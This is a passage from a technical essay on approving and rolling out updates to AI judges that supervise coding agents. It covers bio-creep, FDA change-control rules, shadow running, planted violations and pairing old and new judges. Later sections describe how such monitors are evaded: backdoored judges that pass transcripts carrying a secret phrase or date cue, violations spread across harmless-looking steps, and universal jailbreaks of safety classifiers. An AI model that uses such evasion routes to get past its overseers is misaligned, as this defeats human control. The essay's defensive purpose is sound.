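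The easiest source of labels is the old judge, since the company already trusts it. But if its verdicts served as the labels, the new judge would score 96% in the example, and all 300 of its corrections would count as errors. The old judge is least reliable on the cases that prompted the update. It flags about half the transcripts that use the new library's safe setup call, so a new judge that had learned to accept the call would look worse than one that had not. The old judge's verdicts are still useful on long-familiar kinds of violation, mainly as a reason for a person to review the transcript.

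A different model would avoid this circularity but make errors of its own. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested judges on 54 collections of code. Experts had scored only 15 of them, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. The paper calls this a real weakness, because most of its results measure agreement with that model.

### Combining a few human labels with many from a model

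A model's labels are more useful if people check a random sample of them and the company corrects for the errors they find. Prediction-powered inference does this in a simple way:

estimate = model's average on the large set − (model's average − people's average on the small set)

Suppose the company runs both judges on a month's traffic and they disagree on 4,000 cases, or 4%. People label a random 400 of these and agree with the new judge on 300, or 75%. A third model labels the other 3,600 and agrees with the new judge on 80%. The model also labels the 400 that people labelled and agrees with the new judge on 324, or 81%, which is 6 points higher than the human figure. Subtracting those 6 points from 80% gives a corrected estimate of 74%. The new judge is therefore more accurate by 0.04 × (0.74 − 0.26), or about 1.9 points.

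The gain in precision depends on how often the model and the people disagree. If they disagreed on 40 of the 400, the margin of error on the 74% is about 3.3 points, compared with 4.2 points for the human labels alone. Adding the model's 3,600 labels therefore improves precision about as much as adding 260 more human labels would.

An older method, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, measures how often the model is right when people say yes and how often it is right when they say no, then uses those two rates to correct the model's total. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this method for model judges. On the company's numbers it gives 73.5%, almost the same result. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples.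 A refined version is more precise still because it gives the model's labels less weight when they are poor.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that if the labelling model is no more accurate than the model under test, no statistical method for correcting its labels can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. A company testing a new supervisor is likely to run into this limit, because if it had a model that was clearly better at judging transcripts, it would probably use that model as the supervisor.

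These methods also assume that people check a random sample and that one correction fits every case. The third model may make different errors on flags the new judge dropped than on flags it added, so the company should measure the third model's errors on each group separately.

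## Approving a long series of updates

Comparing a new judge with the one it replaces tests a single update, but a supervisor that stays in use for years goes through many. Suppose the invented company updates its judge every month and lets each version miss up to six more of the 600 validated violations than the version before it, a non-inferiority margin of one percentage point. If the first judge catches all 600 and every update uses the whole margin, the judge misses 6 violations after one update, 12 after two and 72 after twelve. All twelve updates pass, but the share of violations the judge catches falls from 100% to 88%.

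Anyone who looked up the original result would notice the loss. It is easier to miss if the company compares versions only on current traffic, because then nobody still runs the first version and each monthly report shows a change of only one point.

Medical statisticians call the problem bio-creep. A new drug can win approval if it is not much worse than an existing one. If each trial compares the new drug with the most recently approved one, successive drugs can get gradually worse.

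Bio-creep would help an attacker who poisons every update a little, but honest developers can cause it too. The company might move its judge to a cheaper model, then shorten the transcripts it reads, then tune it to raise fewer false alarms. Each change has a good reason but makes the judge miss a few more violations.

A test at the usual 5% level will also, by chance, wrongly pass one in twenty updates that lie just beyond the margin. If developers submit twelve such updates, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%.

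### Six approval policies

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied how bio-creep could affect medical software. Until 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved only "locked" algorithms and reviewed each later change separately. That year it proposed letting manufacturers approve their own updates under a procedure agreed with the agency in advance, but it didn't specify what the procedure should be.

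Feng and colleagues measured performance by sensitivity, the share of ill patients that the software identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients that it clears. For a supervisor, the equivalents are the share of violations it flags and the share of clean cases it passes. Let *m*ₖ(*f*) be the performance of version *f* on measure *k*, and εₖ the margin for that measure. A new version *g* is an acceptable replacement for *f* if

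*m*ₖ(*g*) ≥ *m*ₖ(*f*) − εₖ for every measure, and *m*ₖ(*g*) > *m*ₖ(*f*) for at least one

Requiring each update to improve on at least one measure rules out updates that lose a little on everything. The margins can differ between measures, so a supervisor's owner could allow a loss of half a point on violations and two points on clean cases.

Feng and colleagues compared six policies:

- Approve every update.
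- Approve an update if it is acceptable compared with the latest approved version.
- Approve it if it is acceptable compared with the first version.
- Approve it if it is acceptable compared with every version approved so far, and limit the expected number of bad approvals (the "fixed budget" policy below).
- Do the same, but raise the limit whenever the developer proves a real improvement (the "growing budget" policy).
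- Never update.

The acceptability test doesn't prevent bio-creep if the owner compares each update only with the version before it. Suppose the margin is 5 points on both measures, and each update is 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure gets worse. Every update passes, but each pair lowers both measures by 1.25 points, so 20 updates lower both by 12.5 points. If the owner compared each update with the first version instead, the second would fail because it is worse on both measures.

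### How the policies performed

Feng and colleagues simulated this decline and three other patterns of updates 50 times each. The table shows the average of sensitivity and specificity, in per cent, calculated from their results. The first column of results is for the version in use at the end, and the others are averages over the whole simulation.

| Policy | Steady decline | Rise and fall | Growing data | Large gains |
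|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | not reported | 76.2 | 92.5 | 79.0 |
| Compare with the latest | 71.7 | 79.1 | 86.0 | 77.1 |
| Compare with the first | 77.9 | 76.6 | 86.5 | 77.9 |
| Compare with all, fixed budget | 78.0 | 78.7 | 84.2 | 75.3 |
| Compare with all, growing budget | 78.0 | 78.7 | 84.2 | 75.7 |
| Never update | 78.8 | 69.7 | 63.1 | 68.2 |

In the steady decline, comparing each update with the latest version led to about nine approvals over 200 rounds and a loss of about 7 points on each measure. The loss was less than 12.5 points because not every update passed the test. The other three policies that tested updates each approved about one and lost about a point. Feng and colleagues left out the policy of approving everything because it always ended with a useless classifier.

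In the rise-and-fall simulation, the proposed versions improved for fifteen rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of getting worse and ten of getting better. Comparison with the latest version did best, though by less than half a point. It seems to have avoided bio-creep because the declining versions got worse on both measures at the same time and so failed the test. It beat the two budget policies because its less demanding significance level let it approve good updates sooner.

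Comparing each update with the first version worked poorly in the same simulation. The first version scored only 69.7%, so nearly every later version passed, including some much worse than the one already in use. The invented company could have the same problem. If an update cut its judge's false-alarm rate from 2% to 1%, comparing later updates with the first version at a one-point margin would still allow one that raised the rate to 3%.

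In the last two columns, new versions were usually better than old ones, so approving everything came out ahead. The policies that tested updates averaged 6 to 8 points less with growing data and 1 to 4 points less with large gains. Most of that cost was delay. In both simulations, all the policies that allowed updates ended with versions of about the same quality. (The paper's text says that the final versions under the growing budget and under comparison with the latest differed by 4% in the large-gains simulation. Its results table shows no difference at the end and a gap of about 1.3 points on average.)

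An owner can't choose a policy from these averages without knowing which pattern future updates will follow. But only some of the losses are temporary. When updates were good, the cautious policies lost up to 8 points on average but had caught up by the end. In the steady decline, the policy of comparing updates with the latest version was still 7 points down at the end, and its loss would have kept growing.

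### Comparing with every version, within an error budget

If a new version has to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far, then on each measure

*m*ₖ(new) ≥ best *m*ₖ so far − εₖ

The total loss can therefore never exceed one margin, however many updates there are, and the standard rises whenever a version improves. This holds only if the tests are right, and over a long series some will be wrong by chance. Feng and colleagues limit those errors with a budget. Their procedure, slightly simplified, is as follows:

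1. When a developer proposes a version, give its test a share α of the budget. This share is the chance of wrongly approving the version.
2. Compare the version with the oldest approved version, then the next oldest, and stop at the first failure.
3. If the data don't settle the matter, test again as more arrive, up to a waiting time fixed in advance. The repeated tests together may use no more than the original share.
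4. Once the test is more than a set number of rounds in the past, return its share to the budget.

Each comparison in the second step can use the full share. A version can be wrongly approved only if it passes its comparison with the oldest version that it is too poor to replace, and the chance of that is at most α.

The simulations used a budget of 0.2 over a window of 15 rounds:

sum of α over the window ≤ 0.2

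For the invented company, this would mean an average of at most 0.2 bad approvals in 15 monthly updates, or about one every six years. Splitting that allowance evenly across the 15 tests would give each a 1.3% chance of error instead of the usual 5%. To keep an 80% chance of approving a given good update, the company would need about 50% more labels per test.

The budget must eventually be restored, because with an endless window the early tests would use it up and the owner could never approve another update. The guarantee therefore covers any one window but not the whole time the supervisor is in use.

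The growing budget allows more errors when the developer has proved improvements:

(sum of α over the window) / (1 + proven improvements in the window) ≤ 0.2

A proven improvement is a version that is no worse than the last proven improvement on any measure and better on at least one. One proven improvement doubles the budget to 0.4. Feng and colleagues count improvements rather than approvals because otherwise a developer could increase the budget by switching back and forth between two versions that are acceptable replacements for each other.

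The growing budget suits software whose owner cares about average quality and can tolerate occasional drops, but it seems less suitable for a supervisor. A judge that raised fewer false alarms but missed just as many violations would count as an improvement, and this would make it easier for a later version that misses more violations to pass by mistake. The fixed budget doesn't have this problem and did almost as well in the simulations.

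### When the cases change

Both budget policies assume a stable population, so that data from earlier rounds still describe the cases a new version will face. But owners mostly update a supervisor because the cases have changed, so the guarantee is weakest for the updates where they most need it.

Feng and colleagues tested this with versions whose performance rose and fell over time. Every proposed version was worse on average than the one in use. When the performance of the old and new versions rose and fell together, the fixed budget still kept bad approvals rare. When it rose and fell at different times, a bad version could look better for a while. The policy then approved less than one update on average, but performance over the whole period was about 2.5 points lower than with no updates. Feng and colleagues recommend checking that the ranking of versions is reasonably stable before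 using either policy.

Comparison with the first version also becomes a weaker check as cases change. The invented company's original judge now misses about 14 of the 100 violations that agents commit each month. A new version that misses 15 of them would pass with a one-point margin, even though it is far worse than the original judge was at its validation. The company can avoid this by also setting a fixed minimum, such as catching 95% of current violations.

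The alternative is to compare versions only on the original 600 violations, where the first version's results can't change. But that set includes few of the new kinds of violation, and a rule change can make some of its labels wrong.

Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, responded to the problem of changing populations with a policy that learns how readily to approve. It has two main parts. The system can abstain from a case at a fixed cost δ, for example by passing it to a doctor. And the policy runs several approval strategies side by side, from always abstaining to approving everything, and gives more weight to those that have done well:

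new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−λ × loss in the last round)

The learning rate λ sets how fast the weights change. With λ = 1.6, about the value in Feng's simulations, two strategies that start with equal weights and have average losses of 0.1 and 0.2 would have weights of 87% and 13% after twelve rounds. The system then combines the versions that the strategies favour, in proportion to these weights.

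Feng proves that, with suitable settings, the expected average loss stays below δ plus a margin, even if the developer proposes bad versions and the population shifts in response to the software. The proof requires only that every possible version's average loss changes by at most a known amount from one period to the next. But the guarantee can be loose. In Feng's simulations, the guaranteed limit was 1.6 times the loss from abstaining.

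The policy did better in practice than the guarantee suggests. In simulations with both stable and shifting populations, the version with twelve strategies matched or beat the best fixed strategy every time. Feng also tested the policy on the records of more than 40,000 intensive-care patients, where a frozen model's loss in predicting deaths rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over ten years. Approving every quarterly update gave an average loss of 0.075, and the learning policy came close at about 0.08. On Yelp reviews, a frozen model's average error in predicting star ratings rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars over about ten years. Repeated statistical tests did best there, and the learning policy did almost as well.

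Feng concludes that no policy is necessarily safe without the option to abstain, not even keeping the first version. That seems right for supervisors too, since a frozen supervisor's performance can still decay.

The invented company would struggle to use the policy as it stands, because the policy learns from a single average loss on a random sample of labelled cases. Feng's simulations used 75 cases a round. If one transcript in a thousand contained a violation, a sample of 75 would include one about once every 13 rounds, so the policy would learn almost entirely from false alarms. The company could score known violations separately, but Feng leaves controlling several measures at once to future work.

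### Rules for planned changes

The FDA's 2019 proposal became law in December 2022, when the US Congress added a section on "predetermined change control plans" to the act that governs medical devices. A manufacturer can submit such a plan with its application to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again.

According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan for an AI device should have three parts:

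- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, with criteria for acceptance fixed in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks

A plan can cover both manual changes and changes that software makes automatically. The guidance isn't binding, though parts of it restate the law. The FDA reissued it in August 2025 (on the 18th, according to National Law Review), and *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) keeps the same three parts.

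One rule in the law directly counters bio-creep. Many devices reach the American market because their manufacturers show that they are equivalent to a device already on sale. If the older device has a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version that the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. A string of small losses under one company's plan therefore can't lower the standard for its competitors. Losses can still build up from one device to the next, since a newly cleared device can serve as the comparison for a later one.

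Most AI devices still don't have a plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%). More than half of the 28 were in radiology. The number of AI devices is growing quickly. *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations* counted 331 authorisations in 2025 and 1,430 since 1995.

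One update made under a plan has published results. The program Fibresolve helps doctors diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis from scans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared its second version with the one the FDA had authorised, on the same 300 patients. The new version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. When these are missing, it uses the old version, as it did for 29 patients.

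| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The plan set a non-inferiority margin of 10 points in advance, and the new version passed easily. The two versions disagreed on only ten patients. Judging by the reported rates, the new version was right about eight of them, which is encouraging but weak evidence of an improvement. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes Fibresolve, and they tested the update on the same patients as the original. They acknowledge that this does not replace a test on new patients.

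A margin of 10 points is large for a program that finds 41% of cases. If each version only had to come within 10 points of the latest one, sensitivity could fall to almost nothing in four updates. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues say in some places that new versions are compared with the originally authorised version, and in others that they are compared with the prior version. These are the same for the second version but will differ for the third. However, the plan also requires every version to meet the original targets of more than 30% sensitivity and more than 80% specificity, which stay fixed across updates.

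Article 43 of the European Union's AI Act also allows for planned changes. After any substantial modification, a system that the Act classes as high-risk needs a new conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements. If a system keeps learning in use, a change to it doesn't count as substantial when the provider determined the change at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The article sets no margin and has no rule for which earlier version a changed system should be compared with, so it offers no specific protection against bio-creep.

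A judge that reviews coding agents isn't a medical device and probably isn't high-risk under the AI Act, so neither set of rules would bind the invented company. But the company could borrow the idea of writing down the permitted changes, the tests and the criteria before anyone builds the new version. Developers who want to release a finished version may be tempted to choose a margin that it meets.

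### A schedule for repeated approvals

Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could carry out a full analysis every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between. A supervisor that changes every month needs full checks more often. For the invented company, a schedule might look like this:

| When | Test | Compare with | Refuse the update if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every update | Labels on disagreements in current traffic | The latest version | Accuracy could be more than one point lower |
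| Every update | The 600 original violations | The first version | It misses more than one |
| Every third update | Full validation, with recent violations and a new search for attacks | Every approved version, and a fixed minimum | It fails any comparison or falls below the minimum |
| A new base model or major change of rules | Full validation at once | As above | As above |

If a version misses two of the 600 cases, the upper limit on its miss rate is just over 1%. The company therefore has to reject that version if it wants to show that the total loss is less than one point. Reusing the same cases also weakens the result, as with any test set.

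The interval between full validations depends on how much hidden loss the company can accept. The original violations can't reveal a loss on new kinds of case, where only the comparison with the latest version applies. If the company can accept a total loss *L* on those cases, and each update may lose up to ε, then

updates between full validations ≤ *L*/ε

With *L* = 3 points and ε = 1 point, the company needs a full validation every three updates. Without one, two years of monthly updates at the same margin could lose 24 points. Reducing the margin to a quarter of a point would extend the interval to twelve updates, but each comparison would need about 16 times as many labels, because the number of labels grows with 1/ε².

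Running the first version again measures the total change more accurately than adding up the monthly measurements. In the earlier example, the comparison of two judges on 10,000 transcripts had a margin of error of about 0.4 points. Adding up twelve such comparisons gives a margin of error of about 1.3 points, even if none of them is biased. If the first and latest judges disagreed on 10% of 10,000 transcripts, a direct comparison would have a margin of error of about 0.6 points. People would have to label about 1,000 disagreements, but only once.

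The company therefore has to keep the first version usable, along with any later version that set a new best result. If it rents its judge, the provider will eventually shut the old version down. Before then, the company should run the old version on a large batch of recent transcripts and store the verdicts, so that it can at least compare later versions with the old one on those transcripts.

After a full validation, the company may want to make the newest version the reference for later comparisons. Sometimes it has to, for example when the rules have changed so much that the first version's verdicts are no longer useful. But each new reference can be one margin worse than the last, so bio-creep resumes, though more slowly. With a one-point margin and a new reference every quarter, the judge could still lose four points a year. Only the fixed minimum limits that loss, so whoever approves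 the updates shouldn't be able to lower it to let a particular version pass.

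## Introducing a new version in stages

Once the invented company has approved a new judge, a gradual handover is safer than switching over in a day, because a fault that the tests missed will affect fewer transcripts before somebody notices it. The table gives one possible plan. Many people should be able to stop the new judge, but only the person who approved it should be able to restart it.

| Stage | Entry condition | What the company measures | Who can stop it | Return to the old judge if |
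|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun of last month's transcripts | The new judge has passed its tests and inspection | Changed verdicts, running time, failures | The engineers running it | It misses a past incident that the old judge caught |
| Shadow running on all traffic for a month | The engineers can explain the changed verdicts | Number of flags, disagreements, planted violations | The engineers and the head of the review team | It raises fewer than 1,500 or more than 2,500 flags, or misses a planted violation of a familiar kind |
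| Authority over 5% of traffic, all low-stakes, for a month | The approver accepts the shadow results, and staff have practised the return | False alarms, reviewers' time, appeals, planted violations | Any reviewer on duty | It raises more than 125 false alarms, or misses a planted violation of a familiar kind |
| Authority over 25% for a month, then everything for three | The 5% trial ended without a return | The same, plus what the old judge would have flagged | Any reviewer, or the security team | It misses a serious violation that the old judge caught |
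| Retirement of the old judge | Three months of full authority without a return | The usual monthly checks | The approver | The new judge develops a serious fault that the stored old judge doesn't have |

In the first two stages, the old judge still makes the decisions, so stopping the new one loses only time. The rerun uses the software and settings planned for live work, which exposes practical faults such as transcripts too long for the new judge.

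### Shadow running

In shadow running, the new version judges live cases, but its verdicts have no effect. Hospitals test medical AI the same way. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "silent trial" and lists several other names for it.

A silent trial can reveal faults that tests on stored cases miss. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys will need surgery. On images held back from the original collection, its AUROC (the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one) was 0.90. In a silent trial from August to December 2020, its AUROC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, and the model flagged all 523 kidneys.

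The team first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and more often had the problem on the right side. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney hardly helped. The main cause was the file format, because the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to about 0.85. The team had used the first trial to find this fix, so it ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, where the retrained model scored 0.91.

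*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller drop. The language-model system, which finds side effects of cancer drugs in doctors' notes, ran silently on 884 notes from May to July 2025. Its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms (1 is perfect), was 0.72 for current side effects, down from 0.92 in earlier tests. The 0.72 also covers whether the drug was the cause and how certain that was, but the system had scored at least 0.92 on those questions too. In *From prediction to practice*, a model that predicts missed MRI appointments ran silently for 13 months and had an AUROC of 0.61, compared with 0.65 in validation.

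AI companies have published less about shadow running. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic shadow-ran it on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and it would have refused 0.05% of queries. The paper contrasts this with 0.38% for the previous generation in an earlier study, but its own comparison puts the previous generation at 0.073% and two intermediate designs below 0.04%. The new system's clearer advantage is that it needs about an eighth of the computing used by the less demanding intermediate design.

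Shadow running didn't measure the system's misses, so Anthropic also had people attack it. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one attack that got harmful answers to at least six of eight test questions. Cunningham and colleagues call the system the most robust they tested. However, the lower-compute intermediate design had five such attacks in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, testers would find one or none in 198,000 attempts about half the time.

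For the invented company, a month of shadow running should produce about 2,000 flags, half as many as the old judge raises, because the new judge accepts the library's setup call. The month also provides some evidence about misses, because the old judge flags about 86 of the 100 serious violations and people confirm them in their normal work. If the new judge flags all 86 too, the upper limit on its miss rate is 3.5%, though only for violations that the old judge can catch. A longer run would lower that limit. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* likewise bases the length of a silent trial on how often the outcome occurs.

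Shadow running can't measure how people respond to the new version's verdicts, because nobody acts on them. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that a silent trial can't show a reduction in pathologists' workload. This limitation is greater for a supervisor that blocks commands. During shadow running, an agent carries on after a command that the new version would have blocked, so nobody learns whether the agent would have stopped or tried another route.

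### A small share of low-stakes cases

Next, the new judge gets authority over 5% of the traffic, drawn at random from low-stakes work such as agents in a test environment with no customer data. Its flags go to reviewers and its passes stand, while the old judge reads the same transcripts in the background. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends that a first live pilot have explicit human approval, limited privileges and a tested fallback.

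At the new judge's expected rate, 5,000 transcripts a month should produce about 95 false alarms, enough for the company to notice if the rate doubles. The company can also time the reviewers and count appeals. But the trial gives almost no information about misses. Serious violations occur about once in 1,000 transcripts overall. If they occur only once in 10,000 in low-stakes work, the trial would include one every two months on average, and 61% of months would have none. Collecting 300 violations would take 50 years. Adding high-stakes work would bring in more violations, but it would also expose the company to the misses that a limited trial is supposed to prevent.

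### Planted test cases

The company can fill this gap by planting violations of its own among the live transcripts. If it plants 300 and the new judge flags them all, the 3/*n* bound puts the miss rate below about 1% for cases of that kind. Planting violations also tests the steps after the judge, because the company can count how many flags reach a reviewer and how many reviewers recognise the violation. GovAI found these counts missing from Anthropic's published results.

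A single miss should halt the new judge's rollout but not rule the judge out, because a judge with a true miss rate of only 0.1% would still miss at least one of 300 planted cases 26% of the time.

The 1% limit applies to real violations only if the planted violations are as varied and as hard to catch as the real ones. If the 300 cases are ten scenarios with 30 versions each, they may amount to only ten independent trials, which would raise the limit to 26%.

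Planted cases must also cover the right kinds of violation. About 20 of the company's 100 monthly violations are spread over many harmless-looking steps. If none of the planted cases are, the judge could flag all 300 and still miss about a fifth of real violations:

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100% = 20.8%

The old judge can help check whether planted cases are hard enough. It misses about 14 of 20 real spread-out violations, so if it misses only 2 of 20 planted ones, the planted ones are too easy.

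Planted cases may also contain giveaways, such as made-up customer names or unusually tidy code. The company can mix 50 planted violations with 50 real ones and ask people to tell them apart. Someone who guesses will get 59 or more of the 100 right less than 5% of the time, so a score that high suggests the planted cases need more work. A language model should take the same test, since it may notice patterns that people don't. The safest way to write planted cases is probably to start from real transcripts and change as few steps as possible.

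In medical AI, *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* similarly requires developers to document stress tests, such as tests on scans distorted by metal implants, before a system leaves the silent stage.

If the company planted all 300 cases in one month of the 5% trial, they would outnumber real violations by 600 to one, and reviewers would soon assume that every violation was a test. It makes more sense to plant most of them during shadow running, when only the new judge needs to see them, and save perhaps 30 for the live trial. The company must also remove the planted cases before anyone counts violations or trains on transcripts from that month.

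### Wider authority and retirement

High-stakes work enters the trial when the new judge's share rises to 25%. Before this stage starts, the company should set the limits that would trigger a return to the old judge. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* advises suspending a medical system when its performance falls outside predefined limits or it lacks required inputs. The company will have little established practice to copy. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, found that standards for when to act and how to correct a fault remain incomplete.

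An owner can also start with a strict supervisor and relax it later. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a classifier that diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. The August version cut these diversions by about 85% in testing. Because the classifier started strict, most early errors were false alarms, which frustrated users but didn't help anyone build a weapon.

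Anthropic has published less about the riskier step, which was relaxing the classifier. It reports that the new version still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no miss rate and describes no trial stages. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* also reports a 60% reduction in false alarms in cybersecurity. Part of that reduction comes from a rule change that lets users look for software vulnerabilities with the model.

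Emergencies leave less time to introduce a new version in stages. After Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model on 12 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests. Access returned on 1 July. Skipping some stages seems reasonable when an update mostly makes the supervisor flag more, although retraining can also make it miss things it used to catch.

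When the old judge retires, it stops reading transcripts, but the company should keep its weights and software so that a return remains possible.

### Returning to the old version

Engineers can often undo a bad software release by reinstalling the previous version. Reinstalling the previous supervisor stops the new one from making more errors, but people and other systems may still rely on verdicts the new one has already given.

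If the new judge turns out to have a fault, the transcripts it cleared need judging again. Suppose the new judge has had full authority for three months when the company discovers that it misses a kind of violation the old one caught. It has read 300,000 transcripts by then. At the rates in the earlier comparison of the two judges, the old judge would flag about 9,000 of those the new one passed. At ten minutes each, people would need 1,500 hours to read them, and nearly all would be false alarms. If the company had found the fault after a month of the 5% trial, people would have had about 150 transcripts to read, which takes 25 hours.

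Returning to the old judge also brings back its faults, including about 2,000 false alarms a month on the new library. Rechecking an approval from the new judge can't undo what an agent did after receiving it.

Models trained on a supervisor's verdicts are harder to repair. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. A reward signal meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality in ChatGPT tended to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit spread to answers outside that personality, and many examples of it ended up in the training data for a later model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than its predecessor. OpenAI had to instruct its coding agent not to mention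 them.

OpenAI could search for the word "goblin", but a tendency to skip security checks would be much harder to find. The surest repair is to retrain the model from a copy saved before the faulty verdicts entered its training. If the invented company has trained the next judge on transcripts that this judge approved, it has to remove those transcripts or have people label them again.

To make these repairs, the company needs to keep several records:

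- each transcript exactly as the judge received it, with the score and verdict
- the version of the weights, instructions, threshold, reference documents and serving software behind each verdict
- which judge had authority over the case, and what people did about the verdict
- every training set, test or report that used the verdict
- copies of any models trained on the verdicts, saved before the supervisor changed
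- a list of the planted cases

Little is known about how well organisations do this. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI, found limited direct evidence of how they monitor, adapt and retire models in practice.

### Attacks and backdoors that staging misses

Determined attackers may find faults that don't show up in a trial. The testers in Anthropic's bounty programme found no single attack on the cheaper intermediate design that got detailed answers to all eight questions. But Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the programme found universal attacks on it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

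A backdoor can survive every stage if its cue never occurs during the trial. The new judge reads roughly 400 real violations before the engineers retire the old one. At the earlier rate of one cue per 100,000 violations, there is only about a 0.4% chance that the cue appears in any of them. Planted cases don't help unless the engineers guess the cue, and the attacker can wait to use it until the new judge has full authority.

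The cue could be a date in the judge's template, which would keep the backdoor inactive until the trial is over. The company can check for this by running the new judge on old violations with later dates in the template, but it can't try every phrase or topic that might be a cue.

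## Using the old and new supervisors together

While the invented company introduces a new judge, it keeps the old one reading transcripts in the background but phases out the old judge's verdicts. The company could instead keep using both judges' verdicts for as long as it likes. This protects it against some faults in the new judge that no test has found, but it takes about twice as much computing and requires a rule for transcripts on which the judges disagree.

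| Rule | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if either judge flags | Never more than the old judge's | Up to both judges' added together |
| Flag only if both judges flag | Up to both judges' added together | Never more than the old judge's |
| Average the scores | All that both miss, and some that one misses | All that both raise, and some that one raises |
| Use the more cautious score | As with "either", if the scales match | As with "either", if the scales match |
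| Average the weights | Unknown until tested | Unknown until tested |
| Send disagreements to people | At most the old judge's, plus people's mistakes | At most the old judge's, plus people's mistakes |
| Choose a judge case by case | Depends on how well the choice works | Depends on how well the choice works |

A reward model gives better answers higher scores, so the lower score is more cautious. For the company's judge, which scores suspicion, the higher score is more cautious.

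### Why the old limit on misses survives

Under the either-flags rule, a violation gets through only if both judges miss it. Every violation that both judges miss is also one that the old judge misses, so

{missed by the pair} = {missed by old} ∩ {missed by new} ⊆ {missed by old}

and therefore, on any set of cases,

*m*(pair) ≤ *m*(old)

The old judge caught all 600 violations in its validation, so the pair catches them too, whatever the new judge does. The 0.5% upper limit on the miss rate therefore applies to the pair without another test. In the equation from the first section, the update can now lower the miss rate but can't raise it.

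This holds even if someone has poisoned the new judge so that it passes every transcript containing a certain phrase. The company would be unlikely to find that phrase by testing, but it doesn't have to under the either-flags rule. The old judge never trained on the poisoned data, so the phrase should not stop it from flagging the violation.

The rule also prevents bio-creep on the original kinds of violation. As long as the first judge stays in the pair, the pair misses none of the original 600, however many updates the other judge goes through.

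The proof assumes that the old judge operates as it did in validation. The company has to run it on every transcript, with the same software and settings, and without showing it the new judge's verdict. If the old judge crashes or runs out of time, the company should treat the transcript as flagged. Reviewers must also read the flags that only the old judge raises. If they sort all flags by the new judge's score and stop when the day ends, a poisoned new judge can rank a violation so low that nobody reads it.

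### New violations and outdated false alarms

The 0.5% limit covers only the kinds of violation tested in the original validation. Agents commit 100 serious violations each month, and the old judge now misses about 14 of them, each spread over many harmless-looking steps. The pair would miss only four if the new judge caught ten of those 14, and would do no worse than the old judge alone if the new judge caught none.

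The old judge misses 14 of 20 violations whose steps are spread out, so an attacker who knows about both judges could get past the pair about 70% of the time by spreading out the steps and including the new judge's secret phrase. The pair also doesn't protect against a backdoor that the new judge inherited from the old one.

The either-flags rule also keeps the old judge's outdated false alarms. The old judge still flags about 2,000 harmless uses of the new library every month, and people have to read them all. In the earlier comparison on 10,000 transcripts, the old judge raised about 390 false alarms and the new one added 98 that the old one had not. That comes to about 4,900 false alarms a month for the pair, compared with 1,900 for the new judge alone.

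The company could ignore the old judge on the 4,000 transcripts that use the library, which would cut the pair's false alarms to about 2,900. But the old limit would no longer cover those transcripts, which contain about four serious violations a month. An ordinary program should decide which transcripts qualify, because a poisoned new judge could otherwise exempt any transcript. Even then, an attacker could have an agent load the library just to avoid the old judge. It may be safer to give the old judge the library's documentation and test that small change.

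### Requiring both judges, or asking people

If the company flags a transcript only when both judges do, the same argument applies to false alarms:

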